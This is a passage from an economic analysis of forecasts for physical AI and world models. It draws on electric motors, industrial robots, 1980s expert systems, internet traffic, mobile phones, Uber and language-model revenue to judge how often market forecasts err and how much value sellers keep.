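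For physical AI, the IoT is the more worrying precedent, because its sensors worked and most manufacturers still didn't get past the pilot stage. Robot makers will have to persuade many of the same factory managers. A humanoid might be easier to adopt than a network of sensors, since it could take over a person's task without being connected to the machines around it. But it costs far more than a sensor, and if it stops mid-shift it can hold up the whole line.

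## Earlier waves of automation and investment: how long value took and who kept it

McKinsey's analysts blamed slow adoption for most of the shortfall in the Internet of Things. A century earlier, factory owners were just as slow to adopt electric motors, although the motors worked. Market forecasts usually leave out how long a technology takes to produce economic gains and how much of those gains its sellers keep. Economists have studied electric motors and several later cases closely enough to estimate both roughly.

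### Electric motors and old factories

Thomas Edison opened his first public power stations in 1882. In 1900 electric motors supplied only about 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories, and they took roughly another twenty years to reach half. Manufacturing productivity grew unusually fast in the 1920s.

The economic historian Paul David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, used this history to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity by the late 1980s. He treated the dynamo and the computer as general-purpose technologies. Many industries can use such technologies, but they deliver their full benefits only after those industries change how they work.

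In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a long overhead shaft, and belts carried the motion down to each machine. Suppose a factory had 100 machines that needed one horsepower each, and the shafts and belts used another 50. When only 20 machines were running, the engine still had to supply 70 horsepower. Many early adopters of electricity replaced the steam engine with one big electric motor and kept the shafts, so they still needed 70 horsepower. A small motor on every machine would have cut that to little more than 20.

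The larger gain came from the layout. Engineers had crowded machines around the shaft, often on several floors. Once each machine had its own motor, they could arrange the machines in the order of the work, in a single-storey building. A broken belt also no longer stopped a whole row. But the new layout usually required a new factory, and an owner whose old one still made money had little reason to abandon it. If owners rebuild every 40 years, only a quarter of factories will have the new layout ten years after everybody agrees it is better.

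The humanoid robot resembles the big electric motor that factories attached to their old shafts, because both fit into existing buildings. The motor's history suggests that the larger gains will come from buildings designed around machines, such as warehouses with aisles too narrow for a person. In those buildings, a cheaper machine on wheels or rails may do the work better, which would make the forecasts of a billion humanoids harder to defend.

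David described the change from one system to the next as contingent and path-dependent, meaning it depends on earlier choices and on circumstances that may not recur, and he did not claim that every technology needs forty years.

### The productivity J-curve

*The Productivity J-Curve* (Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson, 2021) identifies a measurement problem in addition to the delay. A company adopting a general-purpose technology also has to invest in training, new procedures and reorganisation. National statistics count most of this investment as a cost but don't count what it produces.

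Suppose a company's 100 workers make $10 million worth of goods a year. In the first year of a robot project, ten of them stop making goods to redesign the work. Output falls to $9 million, so measured productivity drops 10 percent. But if the new methods those ten workers develop are worth $1 million to the company, the true output is still $10 million.

In the second year everyone returns to production, and the new methods raise output to $10.5 million. Measured productivity rises 17 percent, to 5 percent above where it started. That overstates the improvement, because the statistics leave out the $1 million of capital that helped produce the output. If the methods lose a fifth of their value each year, and the company could have earned 10 percent on its money elsewhere, this capital costs $300,000 a year. The real gain is then $200,000, or 2 percent. On a chart, measured productivity dips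 and then climbs steeply, in the shape of a J.

After correcting American data for hidden investment tied to computer hardware and software, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the level of total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) was 15.9 percent above the official measure at the end of 2017. An earlier version of the study, by Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), put the gap at 11.3 percent at the end of 2004. It also found that the effect of AI-related investment was still small but growing.

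These estimates rely partly on share prices. If investors value a company at far more than its buildings and machines are worth, the method attributes part of the difference to hidden capital. In a bubble, the estimates would include hidden capital that doesn't exist.

The seller of a disappointing technology can also claim that its customers are at the bottom of the J-curve. The claim is more believable if the customers are paying to reorganise their operations around the technology. A manufacturer that has spent two years redesigning its production lines may be about to see a large improvement, but one that has left 20 sensors running on a trial line, as many did with the Internet of Things, has invested little in the changes that would produce one.

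### What industrial robots added

Industrial robots are the closest precedent for physical AI. *How much do robots affect jobs and productivity?* (Graetz and Michaels, 2015) uses data on robots in 14 industries, mostly in manufacturing, in 17 developed countries from 1993 to 2007. It estimates that the growing use of robots added 0.37 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth. The 2018 version, *Robots at work*, puts the figure at about 0.36.

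Graetz and Michaels compared how quickly productivity rose in industries that added many robots and in industries that added few. Growth may have caused the purchases, since a thriving industry can afford more robots. To address this, they looked at the tasks that workers in each industry did before robots were common, and measured how many of those tasks robots could later do. An industry that employed many welders had a reason to buy robots whether or not it was thriving. This method gave similar results.

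This method can't fully separate the effects of robots from those of other machinery, because work that suits a robot often suits other automatic equipment. The data end in 2007 and cover rich countries, where most robots repeated fixed movements on production lines. Later studies using other methods and countries have found effects of varying size.

Over 14 years, 0.36 percentage points a year adds up to about 5 percent. If physical AI raised the output of a $100 trillion world economy by the same share, it would add about $5 trillion a year, a tenth of Huang's $50 trillion, and the sellers would receive only part of that $5 trillion.

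Robot makers seem to have received a tiny share of the gains from industrial robots. The 17 countries had a combined GDP of a little over $30 trillion in 2007, so a 5 percent gain was worth about $1.6 trillion a year. The International Federation of Robotics reports a record $16.7 billion for a recent year's installations worldwide, which is about 1 percent of that. The share is so small that the productivity estimate probably includes some gains from other machines. Robot owners also pay engineers to install and program the robots, and the $16.7 billion may not fully cover that work. Even if the true gain was a quarter of the estimate, robot makers would have received about 4 percent of it.

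Some of the rest went to customers. Graetz and Michaels found that robots lowered the prices of what the industries sold. The 2015 version of their paper also found higher wages, no significant effect on total hours worked, and some evidence that less-skilled and middle-skilled workers lost hours.

### Nordhaus's 2.2 percent

The Yale economist William Nordhaus studied "Schumpeterian profits", the profits a company earns from an innovation beyond the normal return on its capital. According to NBER's *Who Gains from Innovation?*, a summary of his work, innovators in American business outside farming captured about 2.2 percent of the total surplus from innovation in the post-war period.

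Suppose an invention cuts the cost of making a product from $100 to $90. If the inventor could keep the whole gain, the price would stay at $100 and profits would rise by $10 on each sale. If competitors copied the invention at once, the price would fall to $90 and buyers would get the whole gain. Economists can therefore estimate the inventor's share by comparing productivity growth with changes in prices and profits. Nordhaus found that innovators at first kept about 7 percent of the gain, or 70 cents in this example, and that their share then shrank as others caught up.

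A simple formula turns the 7 percent into a lifetime share:

lifetime share = initial share × r / (r + d)

Here r is the rate at which investors discount future money and d is the rate at which the innovator's share fades. If r is 9 percent and d is 20 percent, the lifetime share is 0.07 × 0.09 / 0.29, or about 2.2 percent.

With the same rates, a technology that saved the world $1 trillion a year would earn its innovators $70 billion in the first year, $23 billion in the sixth and less than $8 billion in the eleventh. All the future savings would be worth about $11 trillion today, and the innovators' profits about $240 billion. The companies' revenue would be larger than these profits, because customers would also pay the ordinary costs of making and running the machines.

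All the innovators would share the $240 billion, including the makers of chips, robots and world models. Investors valued Waymo alone at $126 billion in February 2026. To justify that valuation, Waymo would have to be part of a technology worth much more than $1 trillion a year, or keep far more of the value than the average innovator did.

Nordhaus made a similar comparison for the internet boom. He supposed that productivity growth in the "new economy" jumped from 5 to 15 percent a year after 1995, adding about $75 billion of surplus annually at first. If the companies could keep 90 percent of the surplus, their shares should have risen by about $6 trillion, close to the actual rise between 1995 and 2000. If they could keep only 2.2 percent, the rise should have been about $150 billion, by simple proportion.

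Some companies kept far more than the average. A drug company with a patent can charge high prices for years, and Microsoft kept its profits on Windows for decades because customers' other software depended on it. Nordhaus's total also subtracts the losers' losses from the winners' gains. If one chipmaker gains $10 billion in profit and its rivals lose $8 billion, the industry's profits rise by only $2 billion, even though investors in the first company did very well. A company that keeps inventing can also collect the initial 7 percent on each new improvement, so its share doesn't have to shrink.

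Nordhaus (2005), in *Schumpeterian Profits and the Alchemist Fallacy*, estimated innovators' profits for major industries and for the whole economy, and still concluded that innovators receive a minuscule part of the social return. So a forecaster who assumes that a world-model company will keep a third of the value it creates should have to justify that assumption. An exclusive collection of robot recordings, or a regulator's approval that rivals would need years to obtain, would be good evidence for it. Nvidia's free release of Cosmos is evidence against it.

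### Expert systems in the 1980s

AI has already had one commercial boom, in expert systems, in which the customers did better than the sellers. These programs applied if-then rules that programmers had collected from human specialists. One of them, R1, configured minicomputers for the Digital Equipment Corporation. Senator (2026), in *Implications for AI Research*, puts investment in the field at about $1 billion in 1985.

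Forecasters in the 1980s expected the AI market to grow quickly. International Resource Development predicted that revenue from all AI products and services would rise from $70 million in 1983 to $8 billion within ten years, according to a summary that Laws passed on to other researchers in *IRD Report* (1983). The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the consultancy Arthur D. Little expected "thinking" computers to be a $126 billion business by 2005. The Government of Canada (1985) wrote that the worldwide market for expert systems alone could pass $1.2 billion within five years.

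The market-research firm INPUT made two smaller, more detailed forecasts. Its *Information Services Markets Artificial Intelligence 1985-1990* (1985) forecast that spending on tools for building expert systems would be $170 million in 1989. INPUT (1986) expected AI software and services in Britain, France, West Germany and Italy to reach $750 million in 1991, and called its forecasts "a realistic assessment of future market potential".

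Two estimates are useful to compare with these forecasts. The US Commerce Department's *Critical Technology Assessment of the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Industry* estimated the world market for 1993. Cutter Information Corp.'s *Where Does the U.S. Expert Systems Market Stand Now?* (1990) estimated US sales of expert system tools in 1989, but noted that figures from Ovum, a British research firm, were about twice as high.

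| Forecast | What it covered | Forecast | Later count |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Resource Development, in Laws | All AI | $8 billion in 1993 | About $900 million in 1993 |
| Government of Canada | Expert systems worldwide | Over $1.2 billion in 1990 | About $350 million in North America in 1993 |
| INPUT, 1985 | Expert-system tools | $170 million in 1989 | $80.5 million in the US, or about twice that by Ovum's count |
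| INPUT, 1986 | AI in four European countries | $750 million in 1991 | About $300 million in 1993 for the whole world outside North America |

INPUT's forecast for tools may have been about right, but the others were far too high. The Commerce Department's $900 million also includes systems that companies and governments built for themselves. Independent sellers took in only about a third of it, or about 4% of the $8 billion forecast.

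The market still grew quickly, from $70 million to $900 million in ten years, or about 29 percent a year. The forecast required 61 percent a year, which would have made the market nine times as large after ten years.

Growth didn't make the sellers profitable. The Commerce Department examined four publicly traded AI companies and found that they lost $106 million on revenue of $473 million between 1988 and 1993. Tech Monitor reported that Teknowledge, one of the best-known, lost $6.7 million in a single quarter on sales of $3.8 million, and cut 60 of its 200 jobs. In 1986 Symbolics, which made special computers for AI programmers, expected to grow by more than 60 percent a year, but its sales fell the next year and it lost over $25 million.

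Phillips (1999) blames the business more than the science in *If It Works, It's Not AI*, a thesis based on interviews with people from these companies. The firms sold general tools, and customers then had to collect the rules themselves, which was the hardest part. Most of the software ran in Lisp, a programming language that few corporate computer departments used, and at first it often needed special machines. The firms ended up doing a lot of consulting, which earns less than selling copies of a program.

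Prices also collapsed. Palladian, a start-up that raised more than $20 million, charged $136,000 for a program that helped managers plan manufacturing. It sold the product to a competitor for $30,000 in 1987, and by 1990 a version for personal computers cost $4,000.

The customers often did well. *Expert systems* (Johnson, Hewett and colleagues, 1988), an article based on Ovum's research, described a French bank that cut the time for deciding on a small-business loan from ten days to an hour and a half. An American bank reported that its new fraud-detection system had prevented $144,000 of losses in one weekend. These were early successes, and the article also warned that too many projects still failed. The Commerce Department reported that a system for planning military transport to the Gulf War had more than repaid thirty years of the Pentagon research agency's spending on AI. That claim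 is hard to check, but the benefit would have gone to the army, not to investors in AI companies.

Rule-based software survived as a feature of other products, such as databases. Senator notes that the problems it solved were often a small part of a professional's job. A program that diagnosed illnesses perfectly would have saved doctors little time because they spend most of their day on other work. Similarly, a robot that picks up boxes perfectly might save little time if it can't deal with a torn label or a blocked aisle.

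### Internet traffic and the 100-day claim

In the late 1990s telecoms companies spent heavily on fibre-optic cable, partly because they believed that internet traffic was doubling about every three months. Andrew Odlyzko showed in *Internet growth* that it was doubling about once a year.

Traffic that doubles every 100 days grows about 12.6-fold in a year. A company planning for three years of such growth would build nearly 2,000 times its original capacity. At the true rate, a doubling each year, its traffic would grow only eightfold in those three years and would take about eleven years to fill the network.

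The claim changed as people repeated it. Odlyzko (2010) traced one version to an April 1998 Commerce Department paper, which said that UUNET, a large internet carrier, estimated that traffic doubled every 100 days. The department's source was another company's paper, which attributed the estimate to a UUNET executive. But UUNET's executives had mostly been describing capacity, not traffic, and only on their own network (Odlyzko, 2010). The department thus presented one carrier's capacity growth as growth in worldwide internet traffic. People similarly exaggerated Huang's remark about being "exposed" to the world economy as they repeated it.

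Odlyzko's *Internet growth myths* predicted that the industry would take a long time to use the surplus fibre, and that other bottlenecks, such as the connections to people's homes, would matter more. WorldCom, which owned UUNET, went bankrupt in 2002. Businesses that needed cheap long-distance capacity, including later video services, benefited from cables that other companies' shareholders had paid for.

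### AI data centres in 2026

The sums are much larger now. Nvidia's data-centre revenue, which comes from companies that run AI, was $107.6 billion in the quarter to October 2026, or about $430 billion a year at that rate. This excludes spending on buildings, power equipment and other makers' chips. Meta alone expects capital spending of at least $135 billion in 2026.

Suppose that Nvidia's products make up 60 percent of the cost of a data centre and last five years, while everything else lasts twenty. A year of building then costs about $720 billion, and the data centres built that year depreciate by about $100 billion a year. If companies keep building at this rate, annual depreciation will reach about $500 billion after five years, and they must also pay for electricity and staff before they earn any profit. The largest language-model companies each take in at least tens of billions of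 dollars a year, which is substantial compared with the $100 billion for one year's building but far below $500 billion.

Data centres generate income beyond the sales of AI laboratories. Meta uses AI to choose which posts and advertisements people see, so part of its return appears as advertising revenue. Cloud companies also earn rent from AI laboratories that use their chips, but adding that rent to the laboratories' sales would count the same customers' money twice.

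Chips are riskier than fibre in one respect, because they age quickly. A telecoms company could wait eleven years for traffic to fill a cable, although its lenders might not have been willing to wait that long. A chip bought today will probably be obsolete in much less time than that. But the largest buyers have very profitable businesses to pay for the chips, and customers are using much of the new capacity almost as soon as it opens.

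Today's AI companies also earn far more than the expert-system sellers did. Even after allowing for inflation, the $473 million those four companies took in over six years is about what Nvidia's data-centre business takes in each day. Senator puts corporate investment in AI at more than $252 billion in 2024, compared with about $1 billion in 1985.

Language models have spread much faster than electric motors did, because they run on computers and phones that people already own. Senator reports that 78 percent of organisations use AI for at least one task. But the Commerce Department estimated in the 1990s that 70 to 80 percent of America's 500 largest companies used AI "to varying degrees", while most independent AI sellers were losing money. The two surveys cover different kinds of organisations, and today's companies use AI for far more, but the share of companies that use a technology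 is still a poor guide to what they will pay for it. Revenue is stronger evidence that this boom is different.

World models could follow either pattern. Software that generates a scene on a screen can spread as quickly as a chatbot if computing becomes cheap enough. A world model that controls a robot requires someone to buy the robot, install it and rearrange the work around it, so the history of the electric motor is the better guide to how long adoption will take.

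## Forecasts that were too low: mobile phones, Uber and large language models

In 1993, AI sales were about a ninth of what one forecaster had predicted ten years earlier. Forecasters of the same period underestimated mobile phones by a much wider margin. Anyone who doubts the forecasts for world models because earlier ones were too high should also consider cases where sceptics were wrong.

### A forecast of 900,000 phones

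In the best-known case, AT&T hired McKinsey in 1980 to forecast how many Americans would have mobile phones in 2000. McKinsey predicted 900,000, but the actual number was 109 million, about 120 times as many. The venture capitalist Bill Gurley retold the story in *How to Miss by a Mile* (Above the Crowd, 2014).

Gurley was quoting an article he had found through Twitter, and accounts of the forecast differ. According to *When McKinsey told AT&T that smart phones were a small market*, from the newsletter So What?, which cites McKinsey's website, the forecast was for the whole world. If so, it was about 800 times too low, since more than 700 million people had mobile phones by 2000.

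A 1984 forecast has a clearer origin. The trade publication RCR Wireless reported that Donald Porter, marketing director of Telephone and Data Systems, predicted over 2 million American mobile subscribers by the end of the century. Fewer than 50,000 people had signed up at the time, and the prediction seemed boastful, but it was about 55 times too low. The industry reached its first million subscribers less than four years after its launch in October 1983 and had more than 13 million after ten years, according to RCR Wireless.

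Many early analysts had assumed that 1 or 2 percent of Americans would subscribe to mobile phone service. The 109 million subscribers in 2000 were about 39 percent of the population, so almost all of the error came from the assumed subscription rate. In 1993, with ten years of industry data available, analysts joked about the old forecasts and published new ones that were just as badly low, RCR Wireless reported.

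McKinsey was cautious partly because handsets were bulky and batteries were poor, which was true in 1980. Motorola's first hand-held phone cost almost $4,000 in 1984. But engineers made phones smaller, competition lowered prices, and prepaid cards brought in people who couldn't get or afford a contract. McKinsey had estimated the market for phones as they were then. Li's remark that robots perform well mainly in controlled laboratories is also accurate, but it is similarly weak evidence about the robots of 2040.

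AT&T gave up its cellular holdings because it expected little from them, and later spent $12.6 billion on McCaw Cellular to get back into the business.

However, people repeat this story because the forecast was so wrong, which makes it a poor guide to how often sceptics are wrong. AT&T also made the opposite mistake. Around 1970 it launched the Picturephone, a telephone with a screen, and expected a million to be in use by 1980, but it leased only a few hundred. Applying the lesson of either product to the other would have led to the wrong decision.

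### Uber and the size of the taxi market

In June 2014 investors valued Uber at $17 billion, but Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, thought it was worth $5.9 billion. In *A Disruptive Cab Ride to Riches* (2014), he defined Uber's market as the world's taxis and car services and estimated their revenue at $100 billion a year. About half of that came from estimates for Japan, Britain and the United States, and the rest was his own judgement.

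He expected the market to grow by 6 percent a year for ten years. Uber would win 10 percent of it and keep 20 percent of each fare:

$100 billion × 1.06¹⁰ × 10% × 20% ≈ $3.6 billion of revenue in 2024

Damodaran also assumed that Uber would eventually turn 40 percent of its revenue into operating profit, as the most profitable technology companies do. He considered these assumptions generous. He calculated that a $17 billion valuation would require the market to be three times as large or Uber's share of it to be more than twice as large.

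Gurley, an early Uber investor and board member, replied a month later that the taxi market was the wrong starting point. People in San Francisco were spending about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines when Uber started. Uber's chief executive had since said the company alone was taking in several times that amount in the city.

Gurley's explanation was that a better service gets cheaper as it grows. Suppose a driver needs to earn $30 an hour. At two rides an hour, the fare has to be $15. If more customers nearby mean three rides an hour, the fare can fall to $10. Whether the market grows depends on how many more rides customers take at the lower fare. If a city's customers take 100,000 rides a week at $15, they spend $1.5 million. If the $10 fare doubles the number of rides, spending rises to $2 million, but if it adds only 30 percent, spending falls to $1.3 million.

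Gurley thought that car services would grow to between three and six times the old market. He also estimated that owning cars cost $6 trillion a year (1 billion cars at $6,000 each) and assumed that services like Uber would replace 2.5 to 12.5 percent of that spending. Together, these gave a market of $450 billion to $1.3 trillion. Uber's customers might then spend $250 billion a year through the company, 25 times the $10 billion implied by Damodaran's 10 percent share of a $100 billion market.

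Damodaran's valuation covered the ten years to 2024, so Uber's 2024 results are a fair test of it. Uber (2026) published them alongside its 2025 results.

| | Damodaran's assumptions for 2024 | Uber's results for 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| What customers paid (gross bookings) | About $18 billion | $162.8 billion |
| Uber's revenue | $3.6 billion | $44.0 billion |
| Operating profit as a share of revenue | 40% (eventually) | 6% |
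| Operating profit | About $1.4 billion | $2.8 billion |

Damodaran underestimated bookings by a factor of nine and revenue by a factor of twelve, but operating profit by a factor of only two. His estimate of the market was far too low, but his estimate of the profit margin was far too high, which partly offset the error. He expected Uber to make about 8 cents of operating profit on each dollar customers paid. It made less than 2 cents in 2024 and less than 3 cents in 2025.

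Gurley did better on the size of the market, partly because of delivery, a business he had left out. Customers spent $59.8 billion through Uber in the third quarter of 2026, according to secwatch.observer's *Uber Q3 gross bookings up 20% to $59.8B* (2026). Four such quarters would come to $239 billion, close to his $250 billion. But only about half of Uber's bookings come from rides, and most of the rest come from delivering meals and groceries. Stratechery's *Why Uber is Worth $18.2 Billion* came closer to anticipating this. It argued that moving passengers was only one job for a logistics company, and compared treating taxis as Uber's ceiling to treating typewriters as the ceiling for personal computers.

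Gurley hoped that Uber would persuade people to give up their cars, but the number of cars in the United States has kept rising. *Possible, Plausible and Probable* (Damodaran, 2014) treated the market of people replacing their cars with Uber as only a possibility and valued it at $2 billion to $3 billion. It also argued that most of Uber's advantages were local, since having many drivers in New York doesn't shorten the wait in Miami, and that different companies might win in different cities. Uber later sold its Chinese business to Didi and its Southeast Asian business to Grab, after expensive competition with both.

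Investors who bought shares in 2014 did well, because Uber went public in 2019 at more than four times the valuation that Damodaran had found improbable. Those who bought in later rounds fared worse. Uber's balance sheet and its 2024 profit imply accumulated losses of about $30 billion at the end of 2023. Part of that money paid for cheap rides, so investors funded some of the market's growth.

The Uber case is a strong objection to treating today's spending as a ceiling on the market for world models. A household that would never hire a cleaner at $30 an hour might rent a robot at $3. But Gurley had evidence from San Francisco, where Uber was already selling more than the whole old market. World Labs and AMI Labs have published no comparable evidence for any place or group of customers.

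### Language model revenue

Most forecasts of language model revenue in 2025 were too low, even though the forecasters had several years of sales to go on, unlike the mobile phone forecasters of 1980. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters, people with the best records at predicting geopolitical events, underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better, and company leaders were only slightly too optimistic.

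Other records are consistent with Todd's, which matters because he has long expected fast progress and might have chosen forecasts that make sceptics look bad. He also scored his own forecasts. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, found that she had been too optimistic about most benchmarks for 2025 and much too pessimistic about revenue. *AI 2027*, a scenario of unusually rapid progress, also forecast less revenue than the leading company earned. Epoch AI, a research group, fitted growth curves to the revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2026. The curves implied that Anthropic would overtake OpenAI in December if a recent slowdown continued.

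| Forecast | Annualized revenue expected | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cotra, made in December 2024 | $17 billion for OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2025 | $30.5 billion |
| Superforecasters, in Todd | $90 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| *AI 2027*, in Todd | $38 billion for the largest AI company in September 2026 | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
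| Epoch AI, early 2026 | Anthropic overtakes OpenAI in December 2026 | Anthropic was well ahead by the end of July |
| Todd | $225 billion for the leading AI companies by the end of 2026 | Possibly too high, by his own account |

Cotra's forecast may have been closer than it looks. The survey she answered put AI revenue at the end of 2024 at about $4.5 billion, but she now suspects it was nearer $6.4 billion. If so, revenue grew about 4.8-fold, compared with the 3.8-fold growth she expected.

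Todd attributes part of his error to thinking in equal steps when the trend was multiplying. The same mistake is easy to make with revenue, which rose by $24 billion, or 4.8 times, from $6.4 billion to $30.5 billion. Adding another $24 billion gives about $55 billion for December 2026, while multiplying by 4.8 again gives about $145 billion. The companies had far exceeded $55 billion by July. But multiplying is only safe while a market is far from its ceiling, and as with humanoid robots, early sales don't show where the ceiling is.

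PitchBook's analysts were also too cautious. In December 2025, Wright and colleagues put the total addressable market for foundation models at $25.3 billion in 2025 and $136.2 billion in 2030, growing 40 percent a year. Seven months later, two companies had reached $100 billion between them, although that total and PitchBook's market estimates measure different things.

The $100 billion is annualized revenue, which Epoch AI's *AI companies* database defines as recent revenue, such as last month's, extrapolated over a year. For a fast-growing company, this is much more than its revenue for the calendar year. The three companies in Cotra's forecast had annualized revenue of $30.5 billion in December 2025, but their revenue for all of 2025 was close to $17 billion.

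PitchBook's figure is for a full year, so it should be compared with the companies' revenue for all of 2026. If their annualized revenue grew at a steady rate from $30.5 billion in December to $100 billion in July, and then stopped growing, they would take in about $80 billion over the year. PitchBook's growth rate gives a TAM of $35 billion for 2026, less than half of what these few sellers would earn.

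Two details could narrow the gap, but neither seems large enough to make the forecast accurate. If the "US" label on PitchBook's table is right for this row, foreign customers explain part of the difference. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) also reports that the companies count sales through cloud providers differently. If a customer pays a cloud provider $100 for access to a model and the provider keeps $20, one AI company might report $100 of revenue and another $80, so adding their revenues together mixes the two methods.

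The highest forecasts aren't right just because low ones have failed. OpenAI expects revenue of $284 billion in 2030, up from $13 billion in 2025, according to Peers in *OpenAI, Forecasts and Guesses*. To get there, it would have to grow 85 percent a year for five years, and the investor Jim Chanos has suggested that the company's projections may be "just guesses". OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion in the summer of 2026, three times what it was a year earlier, according to You and Bye. From there it needs to grow about 63 percent a year, and it could fall well short of that and still be one of the fastest-growing large companies in history.

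### Revenue, profit and output

Sales on this scale are good evidence that customers want language models, but they don't measure how much customers gain from them. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026*, a survey published in August, found that the share of companies reporting any effect of AI on their operating profit was flat at 37 percent, while OpenAI's revenue tripled over roughly the same period.

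Software can benefit a company without raising its profit. Suppose a law firm pays $60,000 a year for an AI system that saves each of its 100 salaried lawyers two hours a week. If they use the time to check contracts more carefully or to go home earlier, the lawyers and their clients are better off, but the firm's profit falls by $60,000. Profit rises only if the firm takes on more cases, cuts staff or charges more, and even then competition may force it to pass the gain on to clients.

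Economists disagree widely about how much AI will add to output. In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity in the United States by no more than 0.66 percent over ten years. Goldman Sachs' economists estimated in 2023 that generative AI could raise world GDP by 7 percent, or almost $7 trillion a year, over ten years.

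Acemoglu multiplied four numbers. AI could do or help with about 20 percent of the work in the economy. Companies would find it worthwhile in about 23 percent of that work within ten years. Where they used it, they would save about 27 percent of labour costs, and labour made up about 53 percent of the cost of the work:

20% × 23% × 27% × 53% ≈ 0.66%

On a task that costs $100, for example, $53 goes on labour, and AI saves $14 of it.

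Goldman Sachs started from a similar figure, that AI could automate about a quarter of current work. Its forecast differs from Acemoglu's mostly because the bank's economists assumed widespread adoption, larger savings, and new jobs for most of the workers whom AI replaced. Changing Acemoglu's inputs shows how much the assumptions about adoption and savings matter.

| Scenario | Exposed work where AI is worth using | Labour cost saved | Gain in productivity |
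|---|---|---|---|
| Acemoglu's estimate | 23% | 27% | 0.66% |
| Companies use AI in all exposed work | 100% | 27% | 2.9% |
| The same, with larger savings | 100% | 60% | 6.4% |

The last row is close to Goldman Sachs' 7 percent, although the bank's figure is for world GDP and includes some effects that this formula omits.

Evidence since then suggests that adoption will be higher than Acemoglu estimated. His inputs imply that companies will use AI profitably in about 4.6 percent of all work (23 percent of 20 percent) by the mid-2030s. Todd reports that people were already using AI to help with 5.7 percent of work tasks at the end of 2025, more than the 4 percent most forecasters had expected. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because Todd's includes uses that may save nothing, such as asking a chatbot to polish an email. Acemoglu's 23 percent also came from a study of computer vision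 rather than language models, and was based on AI systems from several years ago.

A sceptic in 2024 who doubted both AI's revenue and its effect on GDP would have been badly wrong about revenue but right so far about GDP. Todd, who thinks almost everyone underestimated AI, agrees that it has had no large effect on GDP or employment yet, as he and most other forecasters expected. Forecasters of world models will face the same gap between revenue and output, because Nvidia could sell a great many chips for robots years before the robots raise output.

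### What language models had from the start

People could use language models on devices they already owned. When OpenAI put ChatGPT on a free website in November 2022, anyone with a browser could try it right away. One chip can also serve many chatbot users at once, because each person spends most of the time reading or typing. But a generated world may need a chip for every user.

The training data also already existed. People had spent decades putting text online, and a model that learns by predicting the next word needs no extra labels, because the text already contains that word. Video is also plentiful, but it doesn't record the forces and motor actions that a robot's world model has to learn from.

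Language models were also useful before they were reliable. A programmer who gets ten lines of bad code from a chatbot runs it, sees the error and asks again, losing a minute or two. Errors in generated games do about as little harm, but a robot's errors are more serious, so robots have to be much more reliable before ordinary customers will buy them.

World-model companies may overcome some of these disadvantages. In 2024, Google DeepMind trained its first Genie model on videos of platform games with no record of which buttons the players pressed, and the model still learned a set of possible actions. Inferring the forces in a human hand from video would be much harder, but it would remove a large part of the data problem. World-model companies also start with chips, data centres and paying developers that the language model companies had to wait for.

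Slow early sales of world models would be weak evidence that their market will stay small. OpenAI began selling access to its GPT-3 model in 2020 and earned little from it for two years. An analyst who judged the market for language models by their sales in 2021 would have underestimated it, as earlier forecasters did with mobile phones.

Wright and colleagues expect warehouse robots and world models for games to take longer to commercialise than AI for radiology or customer service. That order is plausible, but their forecast for foundation models, which already had millions of paying customers, proved too low within a year.

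## A test for trillion-dollar forecasts, applied to world models

The forecasts for expert systems and mobile phones are famous because they were far off, so they can't show how often forecasts go wrong. Several researchers have scored whole collections of old forecasts, including forgotten ones. Their results, and research on railways and share prices, suggest seven questions to ask about any large market forecast.

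### How often technology forecasts come true

In 1967 Herman Kahn and Anthony Wiener of the Hudson Institute listed 100 innovations that they considered very likely by the year 2000. Albright (2002), in *What can past technology forecasts tell us about the future?*, had eight experts judge the list. According to Muehlhauser (2016), in *Evaluation of Some Technology Forecasts from “The Year 2000”*, they rated each forecast from 1 (remarkable) to 5 (absurd), and Albright counted a forecast as accurate if its average rating was 2 or lower. About 45 percent were accurate by that standard. The experts rated the forecast that businesses would use computers everywhere well, and human hibernation poorly. Kahn and Wiener had written that they would probably agree with 90 to 95 percent of such predictions, which Muehlhauser considers hugely overconfident.

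Albright found that about 80 percent of the forecasts on computers and communication were correct, compared with fewer than half in every other field. That is encouraging for world models that run on a screen, but less so for robots, which also need better hands and batteries.

Wise (1976), in *The accuracy of technological forecasts, 1890–1940*, compared Americans' predictions with what happened and found that fewer than half had come true or were on their way to doing so. Predictions about a technology's effects were significantly less accurate than predictions about the technology itself, and experts in the relevant field did no better than anyone else. A market forecast is a prediction about effects, so its author can be right that robots will learn to fold laundry and still be wrong about how many families will buy one.

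Fye, Charbonneau and colleagues (2013), in *An examination of factors affecting accuracy in technology forecasts*, tested nine attributes of past forecasts and found that only the method and the time horizon had a significant influence on accuracy. Quantitative forecasts and those with shorter horizons were more accurate. Experts were good at predicting whether something would happen, but quantitative methods gave better estimates of when. Forecasts that got the timing wrong were as likely to be too early as too late.

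One member of that team then checked forecasts made at least ten years ahead, including some about population and the economy. Mullins (2018), in *Retrospective Analysis of Long-Term Forecasts*, counted a forecast as successful if the event happened within 30 percent of the forecast period on either side of the predicted date. For example, a forecast made in 1990 for 2000 succeeded if the event happened between 1997 and 2003. Of the 435 checkable forecasts, 152 (35 percent) succeeded.

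| Forecasts | Checked | Successful |
|---|---|---|
| Made by quantitative trend analysis | 80 | 38 |
| Made with models | 109 | 41 |
| Made with games and scenarios | 133 | 40 |
| Made by asking experts | 61 | 10 |
| About technology | 128 | 47 |
| About the economy | 91 | 17 |

Fewer than one in five economic forecasts succeeded, and a market forecast covers both technology and the economy. The experts' poor result is less informative than it looks, because almost all of their 61 forecasts came from a single 1964 RAND Corporation report.

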